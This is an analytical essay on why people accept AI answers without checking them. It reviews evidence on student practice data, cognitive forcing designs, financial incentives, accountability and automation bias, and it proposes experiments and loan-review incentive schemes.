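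The practice data cover 3.2 million interactions between 2015 and 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 26.9 percent among college students, 31.3 percent among high school students, and 9.0 percent among middle school students. It didn't change detectably in grade 5. On placement tests, response times on word problems fell 11.6 percent when nobody supervised the students but didn't fall under supervision. This suggests that students probably hadn't just become faster at word problems.

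Students also seem to have learned less. On randomly assigned questions in supervised placement tests, the odds of getting a word problem right fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems (95 percent interval 2 to 44 percent). In unsupervised tests, those odds rose by 85 percent. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes the fall in supervised tests as a drop from about 80 to 60 percent correct. But that would be a 62.5 percent fall in the odds. If 80 percent were correct at first, a 25 percent fall in the odds would leave 75 percent correct.

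The researchers couldn't see whether anyone used AI. Their practice data and test data also come from different groups of students, so they can't show that students who rushed their practice later did worse on tests. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and FutureEd notes that the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. I still think AI use is the most plausible explanation, because I can't easily think of anything else that would speed up only word problems and only when nobody was watching.

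The researchers averaged the logarithm of the time, which gives a lot of weight to very short attempts, so the decline doesn't mean that everyone thought a quarter less. If copying an answer takes a twelfth of the usual time, copying in about one attempt in eight would produce the whole decline among college students.

It's less clear why students would have copied the answers. A chatbot saves time as well as thought, and makes a right answer more likely. Right answers matter most on the placement test, since a poor result can delay a degree and add to its cost. If students mainly wanted right answers, we might expect the time they spent to fall most on unsupervised tests, but it fell more during practice. That slightly favours saving time or effort as the motive, although the comparison is loose because the students and tasks were different.

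Results can be quite different when students can't finish early. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students had a limited time to learn unfamiliar material and then had to show that they understood it. Students with access to AI spent as long on learning as those without it, but learned more. The share of their time they spent writing was 5.3 percentage points lower, and the share they spent reading and searching was 4.4 points higher. If they found writing harder than reading, they may still have used AI to avoid the more demanding work.

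### Why people accept the first answer

People may accept the first answer because the source is usually right, because nothing about the answer suggests it's wrong, or because they have doubts but don't want to do the thinking needed to resolve them. Only the last is effort aversion. Click counts and practice times can't distinguish these reasons, because the person does the same thing in each case.

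The simplest improvement would be to record whether each answer was right and how confident the user was in it before moving on. Suppose 100 people see a wrong answer and 80 accept it. If 70 of the 80 were confident it was right, most of the problem is that people didn't notice the error. The other ten accepted it despite having doubts, so they are the best candidates for effort aversion. Some of the confident users may also have avoided looking closely, so confidence alone can't show how many people were avoiding effort.

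An experimenter could therefore change one thing at a time for randomly chosen users. To test whether users lack a cue to check, the experimenter could highlight the doubtful claim in some answers, both right and wrong, without making it easier to check. If people then catch many more errors, they were willing to check but didn't know where to look. If they notice the highlighting and still accept the errors, the experimenter could then make the check require less thought but take just as long. If people then check more, that would be good evidence that mental effort had put them off.

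It is harder to test whether people accept an answer because the AI is a good source, since they should check an accurate AI less often whether or not they dislike effort. This is clearest when the AI is so accurate that checking would add more errors than it removed, in which case accepting its answer is no evidence of effort aversion.

The main complication with study mode is that users may switch to direct answers to save time rather than to avoid mental effort. OpenAI could test this by delaying direct answers for a random group of users by about as long as study mode usually takes to get someone through a similar problem. If that group switched just as often as other users, they probably weren't switching to save time.

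## Separating effort from other reasons for rejection

Papers on AI tools that make people think often cite the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that such tools work but people dislike them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, for instance, says people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. But Buçinca and colleagues didn't ask participants about frustration, and the questions they did ask give little reason to think that effort was the problem.

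### The meal experiment

The 199 participants, all recruited online, looked at photos of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but tasted similar, choosing each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI found the right ingredient to remove in 75 percent of the meals. In the rest, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

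One of the six conditions had no AI. Two showed the AI's suggestion immediately, with estimates of how much each replacement would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. One of these also showed how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The other three were the cognitive forcing designs: one had people decide before seeing the suggestion, one had them click to see it, and one had them wait 30 seconds for it. Each person used two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each, including three where the advice was wrong.

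| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got both ingredients right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| "I found this task difficult" (out of 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" (out of 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (out of 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
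| Trust in the AI's suggestions (out of 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |

Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of which ingredient to remove. But when overreliance was defined as copying both of the AI's choices, it fell only from 30 to 26 percent, which wasn't a significant drop. Forcing also didn't improve results across all the questions, so participants who disliked the extra step may just have thought it was pointless.

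### What the ratings show about effort

The forcing designs and the designs with immediate advice differed significantly only in rated complexity. The differences in trust and preference could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues called their question about difficulty "mental demand", but difficulty isn't the same as effort, and the two kinds of design scored almost the same on it. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence that forcing felt like harder mental work.

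The conclusion that people dislike the designs that help them most rests largely on correlations. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust it less and to be less keen to use it. But someone who notices that the AI has missed the rice on a plate has a good reason to trust it less, so catching the mistake could have caused the poor rating even if effort played no part. People without AI also did best on the questions the AI got wrong, found the task hardest and liked their version least. If the correlations for preference and difficulty include them, part of the apparent trade-off comes from people who had no AI to overrely on.

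A mediation analysis would have estimated how much of a design's effect on ratings was due to effort. Buçinca and colleagues don't report one, and they had no measure of effort to use in it. Even a good mediation analysis would have left some doubt, because the experimenters randomly assigned people to designs but not to levels of effort. People who felt they were failing might have reported more effort and also liked the design less.

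The 30-second wait is also a problem for the effort explanation because it adds time without requiring thought, although people could use it to think. Over 13 questions, including one for practice, it added six and a half minutes to a study that took 15 minutes on average and paid a fixed $2.50. If people mainly disliked effort, they should have given the worst ratings to the design that made them decide first. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs, but only about 44 people used each one, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

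The results by Need for Cognition are harder to reconcile with the effort explanation. If effort were the problem, people who enjoy thinking less should have objected more to the forcing designs. The researchers split participants at the median score on four Need for Cognition items. People who enjoy thinking trusted the forcing designs less than those with immediate advice (3.56 against 3.89) and were less keen to use them (3.44 against 3.75). Those who enjoy it less rated their trust at 3.93 for both and slightly preferred the forcing designs (3.86 against 3.73), though this difference was not significant.

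The researchers didn't report a test of whether the two groups reacted differently. The difference in preference is of borderline statistical significance, according to a rough calculation from their published statistics. If the difference is real, people who enjoy thinking may have been thinking already, in which case the forcing step only got in their way. They may also have been more likely to notice that the AI was unreliable.

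Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy thinking than to others. When the AI was wrong, the rate of getting both ingredients right rose from 2 to 11 percent among people who enjoy thinking and from 3 to 6 percent among the others. But both groups got much better at spotting the ingredient to remove (from 8 to 29 percent and from 9 to 26 percent). In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on loan applications, most of them with AI advice. They found no significant difference in accuracy or cognitive load between people who scored low and high on enjoyment of thinking. Their study didn't include a forcing step, so it can't show who would object to one.

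Finally, participants in the meal experiment could not leave a design they disliked. They only said whether they would like to use it frequently. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) makes the related point that people's stated preferences about delegating to AI may not match what they do during a task.

### What each rival cause predicts

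The rival explanations differ mainly in what should bring people back.

| Reason for rejecting the tool | What should bring users back | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Mental effort | An equally long step that takes less thought | People accept a longer wait to avoid thinking |
| Lost time | A shorter step, even if it takes intense thought | An idle wait drives away just as many people |
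| Low expected benefit | Proof that the step improves their results | People keep the step for cases where it helps |
| Distrust of the AI | Proof that the AI is accurate | People avoid its direct answers too |
| Resentment at being constrained | Permission to skip the step | Some people do the step once it is optional |
| Fear of error | Private answers that nobody marks | People who expect to be wrong leave first |
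| Wish to decide for oneself | An AI that comments instead of recommending | People prefer thinking first to getting an answer |
| Poor usability | Clearer wording and controls for the same question | People make mistakes with the controls |
| Technical faults | A repair | People leave just after something fails |

Low expected benefit isn't entirely separate from effort, since the expected value of control depends on both. But making the question easier won't help much if people think answering it is useless.

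Distrust of AI and the wish to decide for themselves should often make people prefer a tool that leaves the judgment to them over one that gives a direct answer. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people who trusted AI more wanted it to do more of a task, while people who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted it to do less. Someone with that worry might stop using a chatbot that writes their speech but keep using one that asks what they want to say.

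Distrust can still lead people to reject a tool that makes them think. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites research on algorithm aversion, in which people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make small errors. People notice the AI's errors more easily when they answer before seeing its answer, so a tool could lose users because it got them to think. In that case, making the thinking easier might only help people notice more errors.

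Technical faults also need a test, because they can look just like avoidance in a usage log. For example, the therapist-training software failed to show students the questions they were meant to answer.

### More effort without much more frustration

Chen and Gero also had people write without AI. If thinking caused the frustration, writing without AI should have been about as frustrating as using a prototype that demanded as much thought. The table shows the average increase in each rating compared with ChatGPT.

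| | Mental demand | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing alone | 6.71 | 6.13 | 1.71 |
| User Echo (answer first) | 3.42 | 3.96 | 2.29 |
| Timer Lockout (reply hidden every 15 seconds) | 6.63 | 7.54 | 7.54 |
| Elenchus (Socratic questions only) | 8.00 | 9.21 | 6.54 |

Writing alone and Timer Lockout raised mental demand by almost the same amount, but Timer Lockout raised frustration more than four times as much as writing alone did. One participant said it left them dealing with the "sudden loss of info" instead of developing their ideas. People may accept having to think when no AI is available, but resent it when the software hides an answer it has already written. The study had only 24 participants, and being frustrated with a tool isn't the same as abandoning it, but the difference in frustration is hard to explain by mental effort alone.

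A larger experiment compared required thinking with a delay. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) asked 398 people to write an essay about the four-day working week. One group wrote without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third group started with a chatbot that guided their writing. Once their draft contained a position and a supporting argument, they could switch the chatbot to a mode that wrote text for them. In the fourth group, the writing mode became available after a delay, whatever the draft contained. Each person's delay was as long as a matched person in the third group had taken to unlock the mode.

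People who had to develop an argument first reported more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot (5.15 versus 4.47 out of 7) and spent nearly five minutes longer on the essay. But they didn't report significantly more frustration, and they felt about as disrupted as the other group (3.17 versus 3.09). They then judged a set of AI-written passages faster, so the two tasks together took no longer. These results don't support the idea that extra effort necessarily makes a tool unpleasant, although the study could have missed a small increase in frustration.

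Some people in the experiment gained access to a mode in which the AI would write for them. In the group that had to develop an argument, 46 of the 98 people with access used it, as did 33 of 60 in the delay group. About half never asked for direct help, which is surprising if people are very averse to effort. But they had already done some of the work, and the chatbot stayed in guiding mode until they switched it. They also couldn't paste in text from another chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have used one instead.

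We can't tell from the delay group how much of the negative effect came from thinking. Its members had an essay to write and a guiding chatbot to talk to while they waited, and they reported about as much effort as the people who had to develop an argument. Su and colleagues also recruited this group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Because of a timer fault, 14 of its 94 members did not get the writing mode when they should have.

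Two studies of people's use of direct answers also measured effort. In the fractions experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who got feedback asked for fewer full answers but didn't report significantly more effort than those with the assistant alone. Their average effort rating was 0.31 points lower on a nine-point scale, with an interval from 0.82 lower to 0.20 higher. So people can give up some direct answers without feeling they are working much harder. Yu and colleagues asked about effort only after people had chosen whether to use the chatbot and finished the task, so the ratings measure the effort that remained, not the effort people had hoped to avoid.

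Some people prefer the more demanding tool. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared two assistants for investment decisions. RecommendAI suggested specific funds, while ExtendAI had people write down their reasons and then gave them feedback. Participants found ExtendAI more effortful but split evenly over which they preferred. Many of those who rejected the recommendations found them disengaging and hard to verify. *Why it is worth making an effort with GenAI* (2025), which discusses the same study, reports that people found writing their reasons burdensome but valued having done it. The study had only 20 participants, so the true share of people who prefer ExtendAI could plausibly be between about 27 and 73 percent.

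### An experiment that could tell them apart

None of these studies varies mental effort and time separately while letting people switch to a direct answer. The maze studies varied how hard it was to check the AI, but easier explanations reduced both effort and time. An experiment that separates the two wouldn't be very complicated.

Suppose people use an AI to send customer complaints to the right department. The experimenter randomly gives each person one of three versions:

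- **Passive delay.** The AI's answer appears after 30 seconds, and the user does nothing in the meantime.
- **Long thinking step.** The user spends the 30 seconds answering three questions, such as which detail of the complaint might point to a different department.
- **Short thinking step.** The user answers one such question in ten seconds, and then the AI's answer appears.

The answer should arrive on schedule even if the user finishes early, so that nobody can save time by thinking less. Before each complaint, people can choose a direct-answer option that gives the same AI's answer immediately. This option must be available with one click and without a warning or penalty.

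All the versions also have to lead to equally accurate decisions. The experimenter could use complaints that people in a pilot study sorted equally well with every version, and tell participants that the step won't affect their accuracy. Pay should be the same for right and wrong decisions. The experiment would then measure how much people mind thinking when it brings no benefit. Most real tools don't work this way, but this is the cleanest test of effort aversion.

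Nearly everyone might choose the direct answer if they earn nothing extra for doing the step, so the experimenter could offer a bonus for using the assigned version, varying at random from nothing to ten cents per complaint. People should first try both options on a few complaints, to get a sense of how tiresome the step is, and then make at least 40 choices. A second session a week later would show whether their preferences last.

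The experimenter should measure effort separately, preferably in a group that uses the versions of the tool but doesn't choose between them, because questions about effort could influence the choices. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) has a three-item scale for the burden of dealing with AI advice. One item is about whether understanding the AI was mentally demanding, but another is about how difficult it was to judge when to rely on it, so the experimenter should also ask people how hard they thought.

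### Which results would count against effort

The invented percentages below show how often people might choose the direct answer, averaged over all the bonuses.

| What people mind | Passive delay | Long thinking step | Short thinking step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the thinking | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Only the lost time | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Having any step imposed on them | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both the thinking and the lost time | 40% | 80% | 45% |

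The comparison between the passive delay and the long thinking step is the most important because both take the same amount of time. If people leave the thinking step more often, and the separate group confirms that it took more effort, lost time can't explain the difference. In the last row, thinking adds 40 percentage points to the 40 percent who would have left anyway.

The short thinking step allows an even stricter test. If people leave it more often than the passive delay, as in the first and last rows, they are accepting 20 extra seconds of waiting to avoid 10 seconds of thought. The opposite result wouldn't refute the effort explanation, because people could dislike both the thinking and the extra waiting, but dislike the waiting more.

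The effort explanation would fail if people left the passive delay and the long thinking step equally often, even though they clearly found the thinking more effortful. The experiment would need enough people to rule out a meaningful difference. If each person made a single choice, it would need nearly 400 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share who leave. Repeated choices would reduce that number. If the two versions required the same effort, as they seem to have in the essay experiment, the result could not test the explanation.

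A passive delay differs from thinking in other ways, though, because people can get bored or look at their phones while they wait. A fourth version could have them copy out sentences from the complaint for 30 seconds, which takes typing and attention but little thought. If people quit the copying version as often as the thinking version, they would seem to object to being kept busy, not specifically to thinking.

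The copying version would also give the designer a baseline. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist, has suggested on a statistics blog that researchers judge more elaborate interventions against the effect of simply making people stop and pay attention. If copying helped people catch as many mistakes as answering questions did, the designer could drop the questions. To test this, the designer would need a second set of complaints that includes some the AI gets wrong.

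People could also reject a tool with a thinking step because they fear looking foolish or resent having to answer. The experimenter could tell a random half of each group that nobody will read or mark their answers, and let a random half choose between two equally demanding sets of questions. If privacy or choice made people more willing to use the tool without changing how hard they thought, fear or resentment would explain part of the rejection. Using the same layout for every version would limit differences in usability, and recording every fault would show whether people left because the software had failed.

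The second session might separate effort from the remaining causes, because practice should make the questions easier while the wait for the answer stays at 30 seconds. If people come to find the thinking less effortful and choose direct answers less often, that would fit the effort explanation. If they find it less effortful but choose direct answers just as often, they probably have another reason for rejecting the tool.

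## Raising the value of thinking through pay and accountability

An employer who wants staff to check an AI's answers can try to make the thinking more worthwhile instead of making the checking easier. It can pay for right answers, as the maze experiment did, or make staff accountable, meaning that they expect to have to justify their judgment or conduct to someone else. Researchers were arguing about both methods long before chatbots, partly because many economists suspected that people in psychology experiments reasoned badly only because they had nothing at stake.

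### What money changes

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 studies that compared people who earned nothing, a little or a lot for doing well. Most often, pay made no difference to average performance. It helped most reliably in work that mainly needs attention. All three studies of clerical tasks, such as copying data from forms, found an improvement.

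Pay was much less effective when people had to predict something from several pieces of information, as loan officers and doctors do. It improved performance in two such cases and worsened it in four. Camerer and Hogarth didn't select the studies systematically, so these counts are only a rough guide.

Their explanation treats effort as labour and know-how as capital, and more effort helps only if the person has the right know-how for the task. In one experiment, people studied 28 checks that accountants look for in a company's records. Those who could earn 10 cents per item worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items instead of 9.8. But pay barely helped (16.3 against 15.8) when people only had to pick the items out of a list, because looking at a list for longer doesn't turn up more items the way searching your memory for longer does.

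Extra effort can also keep people stuck on a wrong approach. In 1962, Sam Glucksberg offered prizes for quickly solving a practical puzzle that requires using a familiar object in an unfamiliar way. When a visual clue made the puzzle easy, the prizes cut the average time from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. Without the clue, they raised it from 7.4 to 11.1 minutes, and the number of people who solved the puzzle fell from 22 to 16.

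*Cognitive Biases*, by Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, tested reasoning errors among 1,236 university students in Nairobi. A right answer could earn some students $1.30 and others $130, which was more than the typical student's monthly income. Few earlier experiments on reasoning errors had offered very large sums. Some students got trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Others got base-rate problems, such as how likely a woman with a positive mammogram is to have breast cancer, or had to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule.

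| Problem | Time at $1.30 | Extra time at $130 | Correct at $1.30 | Change at $130 (points) | Largest plausible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 157 seconds | 56 seconds | 38% | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, given as percentages | 303 seconds | 142 seconds | 11% | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, given as counts | 369 seconds | 191 seconds | 25% | +7.5 | 18 |
| Cards with numbers and colours | 175 seconds | 52 seconds | 19% | −4.8 | 3 |
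| Cards about a legal drinking age | 106 seconds | 29 seconds | 59% | +2.8 | 14 |

Students took 39 percent longer on average when the bonus was $130, but their performance improved by a statistically significant amount only on the trick questions. In another task, an irrelevant number swayed students' estimates about as much at $130 as at $1.30.

### Why more effort may not correct an answer

In one trick question, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10. A quick check shows that this is wrong, because the bat would then cost 110 and the pair 120.

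In the mammogram problem, 1 percent of women have cancer. The test detects 80 percent of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of women without cancer. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so a woman with a positive result has about an 8 percent chance of cancer. Someone who answers 80 percent will see nothing that obviously contradicts it, and can reread the question for another two minutes without realising that they should count the false alarms.

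Students also didn't seem to notice their errors. They rated their confidence in their base-rate answers at 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, although about three quarters or more of those answers were wrong. The bonus hardly changed their confidence.

Enke and colleagues couldn't tell whether students stopped because thinking was tiresome, because they felt sure of their answers or because they thought more effort wouldn't help. A rough calculation counts against the first explanation. Each extra minute was associated with about one percentage point more accuracy. If the extra minute caused the gain, it raised the expected pay of a student in the $130 group by about 65 cents, since only one of the two paid questions, picked at random, counted. That is about a sixth of what the typical student received in a day, and it's hard to believe that most students disliked thinking enough to give up that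 much to avoid another minute of it.

A bonus should therefore help people catch an AI's mistakes when they already know how to find them. That is probably why bonuses worked in the mazes, where anyone can trace a path and see that it crosses a wall. A reviewer who has never learned about base rates is unlikely to catch an AI that ignores them, however much is at stake, and training would probably help more. If a bonus doesn't improve people's decisions, they may still have made the effort despite finding it unpleasant.

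### Paying people to ignore good advice

Pay can also make people reject advice they should have taken. In a 1986 experiment, Hal Arkes and his colleagues asked people to predict which of 20 students had won honours. They gave people a formula that was right 70 percent of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. People who could earn 10 cents a prediction used the formula less and got fewer predictions right. Camerer and Hogarth report that accuracy fell from 66 to 63 percent in their text, but from 70 to 64 percent in their table.

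Robert Ashton (1990) found something similar when people predicted companies' bond ratings from three financial measures. He offered the best two of 51 people about $120 each. The prize raised the average number of correct ratings from 4.64 to 5.58 among people who had only the three measures. Among people who also had a score to guide them, it lowered the average from 6.38 to 6.04.

Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people put in extra effort where a simple rule would have worked better. But competition may also have affected the results of Ashton's experiment. If everyone follows the same score, everyone ties, so a person who wants to win has to depart from it. Consistent with this, the variance of the results nearly doubled. A bank that gave a prize to its most accurate loan reviewer could likewise encourage reviewers to depart from an accurate AI's recommendations.

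What the employer pays for also matters. Camerer and Hogarth describe a 1998 analysis by Jenkins and colleagues, in which 41 studies measured how pay affected the quantity of work and only six measured quality. Most of the 41 found a significant increase, but the effects on quality were weak. An employer who pays for each written reason will probably get more reasons, but not necessarily better ones.

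### When accountability makes people think

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces errors of judgment, makes no difference or makes them worse. Accountability is most likely to encourage careful thought when people learn before forming a judgment that they will have to explain it, don't know what their audience thinks, and expect to be judged on how they reached the decision, not just on how it turned out.

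An earlier experiment shows why the audience and the timing matter. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some answered anonymously. The rest expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half of all participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and half afterwards.

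People who knew their audience's views shifted their own opinions towards them. Those who didn't know the audience's views, and hadn't yet given an opinion, considered more sides of the question. Those who had already given an opinion mostly used their thinking to justify it.

The researchers scored each person's thoughts from 1 to 7 for complexity. Someone who only called capital punishment barbaric would get a 1, while someone torn between disgust at the crime and fear of executing an innocent person would get a 3. These scores don't measure whether anyone was right, because the four questions have no agreed answers. A loan reviewer could write a balanced paragraph and still make the wrong decision.

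Tetlock and colleagues describe agreeing with a known audience as a way to avoid the work of weighing the arguments. So if a manager is known to like the AI, accountability could give people who dislike thinking one more reason to accept its answer.

People tend to defend their earlier opinions, which is a problem for answer-first tools. Someone who has to justify their first answer to a manager has a reason to reject the AI's correction, even if it's right. The manager should therefore ask only about the final decision and treat a change of mind as normal.

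Outside the laboratory, people usually know what their audience wants. *Do the Right Thing* tested staff from several advertising agencies in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A researcher quoted by Government Executive (2017) concluded that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, and added that people have to respect the audience.

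Another problem with accountability for outcomes is that good decisions can turn out badly. A reviewer who correctly approves loans with a 5 percent risk of default will see about one in 20 of them fail. If the manager asks only about the failures, the reviewer learns to avoid blame rather than to judge loans. Accountability for the process avoids this. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews psychological experiments that emphasise its benefits, but also notes blind spots in that research. One obvious risk is that people will follow a bad procedure because the manager judges them on whether they followed it.

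### Accountability and automation bias

In the 1990s, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied whether accountability could reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information and thinking about it. Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem because the aid didn't flag it, or to follow the aid when other information shows that it's wrong.

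Skitka, in *Automation*, reports how common both errors were when no one tried to make people accountable. Eighty students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They followed a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half had an automated aid that alerted them to events and recommended what to do. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

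Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't mention, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. They still did better overall (88.7 correct responses against 83.7) because the aid was usually right.

Too much trust doesn't easily explain these errors, because students thought the aid was right about 82 percent of the time, when it was right 94 percent of the time. They may plausibly have been saving effort, since looking at a gauge takes some attention away from the moving target. But students with the aid reported as much effort as those without it and tracked the target no better. They may have just stopped looking for events that the aid hadn't pointed out.

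Attempts to fix this with accountability had mixed results. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested accountability on two groups of people and linked the benefit to those who saw themselves as accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable didn't significantly change their performance, but those who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.

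That last result is weaker evidence, because the researchers looked for it afterwards and hadn't assigned anyone to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Pilots may also already feel so accountable that an experimenter can do little to increase the feeling. Students have less reason to feel this way, and in an experiment from 2000, they relied less on a faulty aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A thesis by Wilkins cites this experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance.

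Evidence from newer systems is thinner. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay alert enough to take over. People generally said they accepted responsibility when using such a car, so accepting responsibility in principle may not be enough to keep someone watching the road. The closest recent evidence on pay is the experiment on fractions, where points with no cash value had no clear effect on how often people asked for full answers.

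### One loan reviewer under four arrangements

Suppose a bank uses an AI to recommend whether to approve each loan application, and a reviewer has to give a reason before making the final decision. The AI is right 90 percent of the time. Accepting its recommendation with a token reason takes one minute, and checking it properly takes four. As in the earlier illustration, checking corrects three quarters of the AI's errors but changes 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, so it raises accuracy from 90 to 95.7 percent.

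If the bank pays 50 cents for each finished application, the reviewer earns $30 an hour by accepting everything and $7.50 by checking everything. Almost anyone would write token reasons at these rates, even someone who loves thinking, so the cause would be the pay scheme rather than mental laziness.

If the bank paid a dollar for each right decision, the reviewer would earn $54 an hour by accepting everything and only about $14 by checking. Checking would pay better only if the bank also deducted more than $7.40 for each wrong decision. If the bank instead assigned a fixed number of applications a day, checking would raise the reviewer's pay, but even at $2 for each right decision, a three-minute check would add only 11.4 cents on average. The reviewer would probably check the applications that looked doubtful and write token reasons for the rest. A larger bonus should lead to more checking,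 but also to more attempts to outguess the AI when it is right.

**Outcome accountability.** Now suppose the reviewer earns a fixed salary but has to explain every loan that defaults. Nobody will ask about a declined applicant who would have repaid, because the bank never finds out. If the AI recommends declining someone and a careful check shows that they are 95 percent likely to repay, approving the loan exposes the reviewer to a 5 percent chance of having to explain why they ignored a warning. Declining carries no such risk, so checking can only get the reviewer into trouble. I would expect reviewers to work carefully on approvals, agree quickly when the AI recommends declining, and write reasons that read like a defence prepared in advance.

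**Process accountability.** Finally, suppose a manager picks one application in ten at random and asks how the reviewer reached the decision, before anyone knows whether the borrower will repay. The reviewer doesn't know which applications the manager will pick or what the manager thinks of those applications. This meets the conditions in Lerner and Tetlock, so it should produce the most thought. Reviewers should give fewer token reasons, but some will learn to write polished ones. The manager can make this harder by asking about a detail in the documents, such as why the applicant's income fell in March.

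| Arrangement | Expected engagement | Expected token compliance | Most likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for speed | Very low | Very high | Accepting the AI's errors |
| Pay for accuracy, fixed workload | Moderate, mostly on doubtful cases | Moderate | Overriding good advice |
| Outcome accountability | High for approvals, low for declines | Moderate, in the form of defensive reasons | Turning away good applicants |
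| Process accountability | High | Low if the manager asks about details | Following a poor procedure carefully |

A bank could test these predictions by randomly assigning reviewers to the four arrangements and including some applications for which it already knows the right decision. It should measure accuracy as well as engagement. If reviewers under process accountability check far more but catch few extra errors, they probably need better training.

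### Whether rewards displace interest

Some people check an AI's work because they take pride in their own work or enjoy the problem. If they are paid to check, they might come to do it only for the money and stop when the payments end. They might even take a small payment as a sign that the bank doesn't value checking much. This matters for judgment-preserving tools because Zerna and colleagues found that a fair number of people prefer harder mental work even when it pays no more.

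Some evidence suggests that pay can worsen performance. In one study in Camerer and Hogarth's review, nine-year-old boys tried to tell apart two faces that differed only in their eyebrows. They made errors 21 percent of the time without pay, and 32 to 34 percent when they could earn money. But this may be because they were too excited to concentrate, not because they lost interest.

Other results are more reassuring. Jenkins and colleagues found that pay had about the same effect whether or not the task was interesting. Enke and colleagues considered whether a very large bonus might discourage people by suggesting that the task was hard, but confidence didn't fall as the bonus rose.

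These findings come from people who were still earning the reward, so they mostly don't address the objection, which is about what happens after the reward stops. An employer could test this by paying a random half of its reviewers for accuracy for a month and then stopping. If they went on to check less than colleagues who had never received the bonus, the bonus would have done some damage. Until someone runs such a test with AI tools, it seems sensible to use bonuses mainly for dull checks that few people would do out of interest.

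### When following the AI is the safer defence

A stronger objection to accountability is that people can use the AI as an excuse. A reviewer who follows its advice on a loan that fails can blame the software, while one who overrides it has only their own judgment to blame. Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that computer systems can erode accountability by weakening a user's sense of responsibility. Managers who then demand more justification could make reviewers more likely to agree with the AI, because that is the easiest decision to justify.

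Following the AI can be the right choice. The people who abandoned Arkes and colleagues' formula would have done better to stick with it, and a reviewer who thinks carefully will agree with an accurate AI most of the time. But agreement becomes attractive whether or not the advice is good, so the manager can no longer tell whether the reviewer has thought about the advice.

Managers can reduce this problem by demanding as much justification for following the AI as for overriding it. If only overrides require a five-minute explanation, the rule discourages people from disagreeing. "The AI recommended it" shouldn't count as a reason by itself, but evidence that the AI is reliable for this kind of loan should count.

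The manager could also hear the reviewer's reasons before seeing what the AI recommended. Then the reviewer couldn't rely on the manager to side with the AI, and would have to make a case from the application itself. This would take longer than reading a log of overrides, but the manager would only need to do it for a random sample of decisions.

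## Changing the interface so that thinking costs less or pays more

The designer of an AI tool usually can't raise users' pay or make them accountable to a manager, but can change how much work checking takes and how often it is worth doing. The net benefit of checking a single answer is V[(1 − p)d − pf] − c, where V is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, p is the AI's accuracy, d is the share of its errors that checking corrects, f is the share of its right answers that checking spoils, and c is the effort of checking.

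| Design change | What it does to the calculation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Make errors easier to see | Lowers c and raises d | People miss errors that nothing points to |
| Ask for thought only on doubtful answers | Lowers p for the answers people check | People treat the other answers as safe |
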